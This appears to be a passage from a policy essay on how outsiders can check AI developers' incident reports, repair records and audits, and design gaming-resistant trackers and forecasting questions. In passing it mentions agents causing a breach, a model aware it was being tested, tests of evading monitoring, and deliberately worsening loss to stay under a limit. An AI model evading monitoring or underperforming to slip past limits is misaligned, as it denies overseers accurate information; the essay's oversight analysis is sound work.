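Someone with access to a developer's systems could use capture-recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from every log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested this by replaying agents' recorded work on a system whose logging components kept stopping and restarting, while a separate ledger recorded the true total. The method compared the surviving logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end. Its 95 percent range contained the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs, or 269 of 300 if the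 23 unusable runs count as failures. Without the record of the end state, the range contained the true total in only 10 of the 277.

The method can also fail without warning. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the end-state record could not show. The range was barely wider than before, but it contained the true value only 19 percent of the time. An auditor therefore has to examine how the logging works, because the width of the range may not reveal the error.

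### Near misses beside serious events

In the English hospital reports, harmless events outnumbered those involving severe harm or death by about 78 to 1. A developer that reports many serious incidents and hardly any near misses probably has near misses that nobody noticed or recorded.

Suppose two developers each report 4 serious incidents, but one also reports 200 near misses and the other reports 6. If the second developer also had 50 near misses for every serious incident, it would have had 200, so about 194 are missing from its report.

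That figure is only a reason to ask questions, because nobody knows the normal ratio for AI agents. A system with few safeguards could really have few near misses, since most of its mistakes would go on to do harm. That would be a different problem, so an unusually low ratio needs an explanation whether near misses are unreported or actually rare.

A high ratio is much less informative, because a developer can easily raise it. If the second developer reclassifies 3 of its 4 serious incidents as near misses, it has 1 serious incident and 9 near misses, and its ratio rises from 1.5 to 9. Recording hundreds of trivial near misses would also raise the ratio. A reader should therefore run this check only after looking for changes in how the developer rates severity.

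### Outcomes the company can't manage

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng tested banks' risk reports against trading losses, which the banks could not easily control. Each bank calculates its own value at risk, and regulators use that figure to decide how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, but if it understates the risk, its losses will exceed the reported figure too often.

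*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations of individual large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Each bank reported a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reported accurately would exceed that loss 0.63 times a quarter on average.

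| Period | Average breaches per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected, if reports are accurate | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

Over the whole period the banks look slightly cautious, but their breaches were concentrated in the financial crisis, which surprised many honest forecasters. High numbers in those years don't prove that anyone understated risk, so Begley and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. A bank whose equity capital (roughly, its shareholders' money) fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, more than twice the overall average. Honest modelling mistakes should not cluster when a bank is short of capital, which is when it has the most to gain from reporting less risk.

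Begley and colleagues found further evidence at a regulatory threshold. A bank with up to four breaches in a year stays in a "Green" zone, while five put it in a "Yellow" zone, with closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Once in the Yellow zone, a bank has already incurred much of the penalty, so one more breach matters less. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some of those banks may have had worse models, but the researchers think it unlikely that model quality changes sharply between four breaches and five.

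Outsiders can test some of AI developers' claims, even though developers have nothing as regular as a bank's daily profit or loss. Suppose a developer says that its monitoring catches 99 percent of serious incidents, and that it caught 198 last year. It should have missed about 2. If customers, police and researchers report 12 that it missed, the true detection rate can't be higher than 198 / 210, or about 94 percent. It is probably lower, because some incidents may have escaped everyone. The calculation doesn't assume independence, but the 12 must meet the developer's definition of a serious incident.

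The banks' reports would have passed easily between 2002 and 2006. A developer's claims may also look sound until its systems come under unusual strain, so a good result from a year without such strain is only modest evidence of better practice.

Allmendinger and colleagues ran a rough version of this test on AI by checking whether companies' securities filings had warned of the kinds of harm that later appeared in incident databases. The share of incidents whose type of risk a company never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But a general warning was enough to count as disclosure, and only about 1 percent of all the incidents led a company to add specific details to its warning.

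Earlier research on cybersecurity gives another reason for doubt. Companies' warnings about cyber risk were once associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to issue warnings regardless of their exposure. The AI comparison also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the filings except Alphabet. And companies have some control over press reports, since they may keep a failure out of the news.

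### Retesting closed flaws

The most direct check on a repair record is to retest a random sample of closed flaws, using the original example and variants kept secret from the developer. The tester should draw the sample from everything the developer has closed, including reports it marked "duplicate" or "won't fix". If the developer chooses the sample or sees it in advance, the results will apply only to the flaws it prepared for testing.

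Suppose a developer has closed 200 flaws, and 6 of 30 repairs chosen at random turn out to be faulty. The best estimate is that 20 percent of all the repairs, or 40, are faulty, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 39 percent. Finding no faulty repairs in the sample would not prove that all 200 worked. If 18 were faulty, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about one time in 20.

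Stone counted only zero-days that attackers had chosen to exploit. A random sample of repairs would estimate the share of all repairs that fail.

A model may fail a retest because the original fix was cosmetic or because a later update undid a good repair. A tester needs the older version of the model to tell which happened, and the developer may have withdrawn it. Either way, the failure belongs on the original record. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a policy of adding incomplete fixes to the original report instead of filing them as new flaws.

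### What outsiders can check in December 2026

| Check | With today's public data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Changed definition, search or rule | Partly possible | Most developers do not publish how much they searched |
| Bunching at a deadline | Possible for ordinary software flaws that Project Zero reports, but not for most flaws in AI models' behaviour | Report and repair dates |
| Overlap between lists | Possible for press-based databases, with a doubtful result | Full incident lists from developers |
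| Near misses beside serious events | Not possible in any reliable way | Near-miss counts under a shared definition |
| Outside outcomes | Partly possible for listed companies | Precise claims to test, and data on private companies |
| Retesting closed flaws | Possible for publicly reported flaws in models that anyone can use | A full list of closed flaws, and access to internal models |

The new state laws will fill few of these gaps, because states will collect reports only of critical safety incidents and publish totals without names. The companies hold the rest of the evidence.

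### Outside audits

An auditor with enough access could run all six checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would work from non-public information, which could include the insides of models, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. For the six checks, the auditor would also need transcripts, dismissed alerts, the list of closed flaws and a way to run old and unreleased models.

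Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to soon reach the second level, where auditors would have more access and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. As of January 2026, neither of the top two levels was technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor may therefore catch a company that carelessly misclassifies incidents, but might miss one that doctors its logs.

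An auditor also has a reason to keep a company happy if that company pays for the audit. Every company in Rice and Weber's study had a weakness in its financial controls to report, but American auditors had approved the controls of about two-thirds of them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

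A company can game an audit, like other measures, by quietly trying several auditors and publishing only the best result. Suppose a developer with poor practices has a 20 percent chance of a favourable opinion from any one auditor. If it tries five and their judgements are independent, its chance of getting at least one favourable opinion rises to 67 percent. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for auditors this way.

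A developer can also limit an audit to its best-run product, or prepare for criteria it knows in advance. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They want auditors to choose their own criteria and protect those criteria against gaming. Even a fair audit opinion can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, so they recommend that findings lapse once the main assumptions behind them no longer hold.

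They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation for poor work. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. That board was already operating when auditors approved the faulty controls in Rice and Weber's study, so the precedent is only partly encouraging. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from greater demand for audits.

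That demand is about to grow. On 3 December 2026, the White House said SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then they must also form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

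Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies' pledges to hire auditors are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments Stan lists don't specify what an auditor may see, who will pay it or whether it must publish its findings. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, so a tracker might accurately record on 1 January that all six companies had auditors even if no auditor had yet examined a log.

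It is also awkward that companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Because the standards are internal, each company may end up choosing the test it has to pass. Illinois's compulsory yearly audits do not begin until 2028, but an auditor who starts in January can at least copy the company's incident definitions, alert settings and list of closed flaws so that later changes can be detected.

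## How to build trackers and forecasting questions that are harder to game

The companies that hire auditors this month may still decide much of what those auditors see, so people who build public trackers can't rely on audits to catch gaming. But they can design measures that make gaming less worthwhile. Each design below has drawbacks, and developers can still game some of the designs.

### Pair each measure with one that gaming makes worse

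A developer can lower its incident count by searching its logs less, so a tracker should show the count next to the share of logs the developer reviewed. A developer can also shorten its repair times by blocking only the reported examples of a flaw, so the tracker should show repair time next to the recurrence rate, which is the share of flaws marked as fixed that fail a later retest.

The simple model of effort shows how much a partner measure can help. Each unit of work on appearance earned the developer *k* points and did *h* damage, which left true correctability at *w*(1 − *hk*). Suppose the partner measure takes away *m* points for each unit of appearance. The developer then gains only *k* − *m*, and true correctability becomes

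w(1 − h(k − m))

With *w* = 1, *h* = 0.3 and *k* = 4, a tracker with no partner measure leaves correctability at −0.2, which is worse than having no tracker. Adding a partner measure with *m* = 3 raises it to 0.7. An *m* of 0.7 is just enough for the tracker to do more good than harm, so even a rough partner measure is worth having.

Pairing one measure with another helps only if nobody games the second one. Search effort, for example, is easy to inflate, because a developer can scan millions of transcripts that are unlikely to contain incidents. An outside tester can guard against this by planting invented incidents in the logs and publishing the share that the developer's search finds. Planted incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, but the developer still has to look to find them.

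### Publish ranges and open cases

If incidents are independent, four in a year are consistent with a long-run average of about 1 to 10 a year. A tracker that prints this range beside the count, as "4 (1 to 10)", makes it harder for a company with four incidents to claim that it is safer than one with eight. Repair figures should also include flaws that are still open, even those the developer has marked "won't fix".

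Newspapers will often leave out the uncertainty range, and a developer that performs poorly can point to a wide range and say that its true performance might be average. The range also reflects only chance variation, so it doesn't account for incidents that nobody found.

### Give credit for self-discovery

A plain incident count can make a developer look worse for searching for incidents, because searching turns up more of them. A tracker can offset this by also publishing the share of known incidents that the developer found before an outsider did. Anthropic found its four break-ins in its own records, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. By contrast, Hugging Face announced the breach of its systems on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its own agents were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena recount.

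Developers could inflate the share of incidents they find themselves by reporting trivial ones. If a company found 4 of its 8 serious incidents itself and then reported 32 harmless oddities it had also found, its share would rise from 50 to 90 percent. The tracker should therefore count only incidents that affected someone outside the company, because victims can sometimes contradict the developer.

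### Separate learning from blame

Wei and Heim distinguish open, confidential and anonymous reports by who can learn the reporter's identity. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for searching thoroughly for problems. They also favour periodic reports for most events. If reporting quickly would interfere with containing a problem, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later.

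But they also describe how academics, policy specialists and employees of rival companies helped everyone understand the Hugging Face breach once it was public, by analysing the facts and asking questions. These outsiders could have done little with only a state summary that listed "one incident".

A reasonable compromise is to name the developer when an incident reaches people or systems outside the company, and to protect reports of near misses and of flaws that staff caught in time. Victims and customers have a claim to know about incidents that reach outside the company, while the protected reports are mostly useful to other engineers. A developer must not be able to keep an incident out of the public count by filing it confidentially. NASA's aviation reporting system guards against this by excluding accidents and crimes from its protections.

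People outside AI developers can also use confidential reporting channels. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. In the FAA's records of wildlife collisions, air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent. Engineers at firms that build tests for AI developers could similarly file reports and add missing information.

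### Let outsiders start the clock

A public registry could give early notice of AI flaws, as Project Zero does for software flaws. A researcher would file a sealed description of the flaw, and the registry would immediately publish the date, the developer and the product.

Mistaken and malicious reports would also start clocks, and AI systems can write thousands of them. The registry could require each report to include an example that its staff can reproduce. Once they have reproduced it, the registry could count the time from the day the report was filed. Reports sent to California's confidential portal, which Cal OES runs, would not start a public clock.

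Outsiders cannot time the response to an incident they don't know about. Arnold and Llerena list intervals that authorities should ask for in such cases, including the time from breach to detection, detection to mitigation, and discovery to telling those affected. The people affected can check the last interval, as the Philadelphia police did.

### Keep the rules open and some of the questions secret

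Hiding indicators makes a tracker harder to game. A developer can't train its model on test questions it has never seen, and it can't polish only the policies graders will examine if it doesn't know which ones they are.

Computer security experts have long argued about a similar question. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply lessons from that argument to AI transparency. They trace the case for openness to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy steals the system. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates false confidence and keeps away the people who would have found the faults.

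Hall and colleagues write about AI systems, but both parts of their argument also apply to scorecards. Hiding an indicator makes it harder to game. But if the whole scorecard is hidden, nobody can spot the grader's errors, such as the implausible zero for Google's model on a bias test. Honest developers also can't tell what to improve, and a developer with a friend on the panel has an advantage.

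A grader can publish a scorecard's indicators, weights and scoring rules, but keep the individual test questions secret and release them after use. Cryptographers do something similar when they publish a method and hide only the key, which they can replace if it leaks. Security researchers also delay disclosure, reporting a flaw privately before they publish it.

Rotating the indicators that count toward a score offers much of the benefit of secrecy without hiding any of them. Suppose a grader publishes 100 indicators and draws 20 of them at random after the cut-off date. A developer that satisfies only 30 of the 100 can expect a score of 30 percent, however it chose those 30. If it had known which 20 would count, it could have scored 100 percent. But random draws make scores noisy, and the same developer could easily get anything from about 12 to 48 percent in a given year. Keeping a fixed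 core of indicators and rotating the rest reduces the noise and makes it easier to compare scores over time.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about whether perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), was easy to game. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or fragment of a word) a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

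In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

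A limit reverses the usual incentive, because a developer near the limit gains by looking worse than it is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes these drawbacks in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

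Loss is easy to game because a worse loss does a developer almost no harm. The developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift from what the model has seen. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan argues that to look worse on a broad capability index, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie.

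Loss also doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good results. Based on figures Kaplan compiled, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
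| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (Kaplan, quoted in Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining scored better in Anthropic's alignment audits. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the model that scored best was also the most aware that it was being tested.

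Others had raised related problems before Kaplan replied. David Manheim, who co-wrote the four-part classification of Goodhart's law, pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or characters instead removes the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment was easy.

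In a comment on the post, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity "very Goodhartable". Manheim answered that most other plausible measures are easier to game, but agreed that a developer could deliberately worsen its perplexity on a known dataset. They were partly discussing different kinds of gaming. It is hard to fake a good loss on unseen text but easy to produce a bad one, so perplexity works better for a contest, where developers want to score well, than for a limit, where they may want to score badly.

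Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), still finds this measure useful for following successive models from one developer. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural measure to track. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning, alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

The capability index can also be gamed, because scores depend on the set-up used for testing. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one. A developer near a limit could test its model in a weak set-up to get a lower score without making the product worse. Kaplan proposes that independent evaluators inside the companies run the tests, and both companies have committed to hosting them. Without them, the index would share much of the weakness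 that Kaplan finds in perplexity.

### Three forecasting questions, rewritten

A forecasting question fails when the company it concerns can easily change the answer. The table gives rewritten versions of three such questions. Company X, auditor A and research groups Y and Z are placeholders.

| | Incidents | Repairs | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad question | Will X report fewer than five incidents in 2027? | Will X's average time to patch be under 30 days in 2027? | Will X get a B or better in the next AI Safety Index? |
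| Cheap way to win | Search less | Leave hard cases open, so that they never enter the average | Sign statements and publish policies |
| Better question | Will A confirm that X searched at least 90 percent of its 2027 agent runs, found at least 80 percent of planted incidents, and had fewer than five control incidents that reached outsiders? | Of the flaws that Y reports to X from January to November 2027, will at least 80 percent pass Y's retest 30 days after the report? | By the end of 2027, will X publish a randomised trial of whether its flagship model helps people do harm? |
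| Source | A's signed letter, published by 31 March 2028 | Y's public log, which lists each report within a week | X's own paper or system card |
| Frozen definition | The federal definition of October 2026, with "significant" read as any effect on outside people or systems | A pass means under 5 percent failures on the original and on secret variants; "won't fix" is a fail | At least 100 people, a control group without the model, and a model less than six months old |
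| Fallback | No letter means "no"; later changes to the federal text don't count | If Y reports fewer than 20 flaws, use Z's log; if Z also falls short, cancel the question | If X has no named flagship, use its most capable public model |
| Who could influence it | X, and A if X pays it | X, and Y through the flaws it chooses to report | X, which could run an easy trial |

In the incident question, "no" could mean that X had too many incidents or that it never let an auditor check. A second question, about whether the auditor's letter will be published, distinguishes the two. Counting a missing letter as "no" is harsh on a company with a slow auditor, but cancelling the question would let X avoid a bad answer by publishing nothing.

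X could still do well on the repair question by concentrating on the kinds of flaw that Y usually reports. Y's staff should not bet on the result, since they choose the flaws and run the retests.

The trial is much narrower than a grade, but no company in the July 2026 index had run one on its current flagship, so a "yes" would show a real change in conduct. Anyone who needs to forecast the overall grade should use the numerical score, with a threshold well away from the company's last result, because a tiny change in the score can change the letter grade.

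### What California's first totals can settle

California's first yearly summary is an obvious source for forecasters, but its anonymous totals can answer only some questions.

| Question | Can the summary settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did officials review any critical safety incidents? | Yes, if the summary gives a number |
| Did they review more than three from company X? | Only if the total is three or fewer, which makes the answer "no" |
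| Did they count the Hugging Face breach? | Only if the total is zero, unless the description gives it away |
| How quickly did developers repair the flaws? | Probably not, because reports need not include a repair date |
| Are frontier models becoming safer? | No, because search effort and reporting can change the total |

A total of zero would settle more questions than any other number, since it would mean every company's count was zero. Something could still have gone wrong without being counted, because the legal definition is so narrow.

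A good question would be "According to California's first yearly summary, how many critical safety incidents did officials review?" If no number appears by 30 June 2027, the question should be cancelled rather than resolved as zero. The wording should also exclude the other documents that developers send through the portal. These include summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from large developers' internal use of their models, which Cal OES asks for every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

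Developers decide what to submit, and officials decide whether to publish a figure, so people in both groups may know the answer to a forecasting question early. Neither group should be allowed to bet on that question.

### A specimen dashboard

The figures below are invented. They describe one developer, Company G, over two years.

| Measure | 2027 | 2028 | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Federal, October 2026 | Same | Tracker |
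| Agent-hours | 20 million | 30 million | Auditor |
| Share of agent-hours searched | 40% | 80% | Auditor |
| Planted incidents found | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 | Auditor |
| Control incidents found | 12 | 30 | Company G |
| Estimated total (range) | 50 (26 to 87) | 44 (30 to 63) | Tracker |
| Incidents affecting outsiders that G found first | 3 of 5 | 7 of 9 | Tracker |
| Average repair time, closed flaws | 24 days | 9 days | Company G |
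| Flaws still open after 30 days | 14 of 40 | 5 of 50 | Public registry |
| Closed flaws that failed a retest | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | Outside tester |
| Safety tests published | 9 of 14 | 12 of 16 | Auditor |
| Near misses, all developers combined | 210 | 640 | Confidential system |

Start with the definition and the search effort. The definition stayed the same, but G searched twice as large a share of its agents' work and found more of the planted incidents. To estimate the total, the tracker divides the incidents found by the share searched and by the share of planted incidents found:

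2027: 12 / (0.40 × 0.60) = 50

2028: 30 / (0.80 × 0.85) = 44

G's count rose by 150 percent, but the estimated total fell slightly, even though its agents worked 50 percent more hours. The estimate per million agent-hours fell from 2.5 to about 1.5. The ranges are wide enough that chance could explain the fall, and they would be wider if they allowed for error in the planted test. The estimate also assumes that G chose what to search at random. Readers can fairly conclude that the higher count is not a sign of more dangerous agents.

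G closed 65 percent of flaws within 30 days in 2027 and 90 percent in 2028, but the share of closed flaws that failed a retest rose from 10 to 45 percent. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time. If the tester drew both samples at random from flaws closed within 30 days, the share of flaws that got a prompt and lasting repair fell from about 59 percent (0.65 × 0.90) to about 50 percent (0.90 × 0.55). The failures alone don't show whether G rushed out cosmetic fixes or a later update undid good ones.

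The near-miss total covers all developers, so it should not count for or against G. The tripling may only mean that engineers have started to trust the confidential system.

The dashboard has no overall grade because G got better at finding its mistakes and probably worse at repairing them, and an average would hide both changes. G itself supplied only the incident count and the average repair time. Someone who saw only those two numbers would have thought that G's agents were getting more dangerous and its repairs were getting better.
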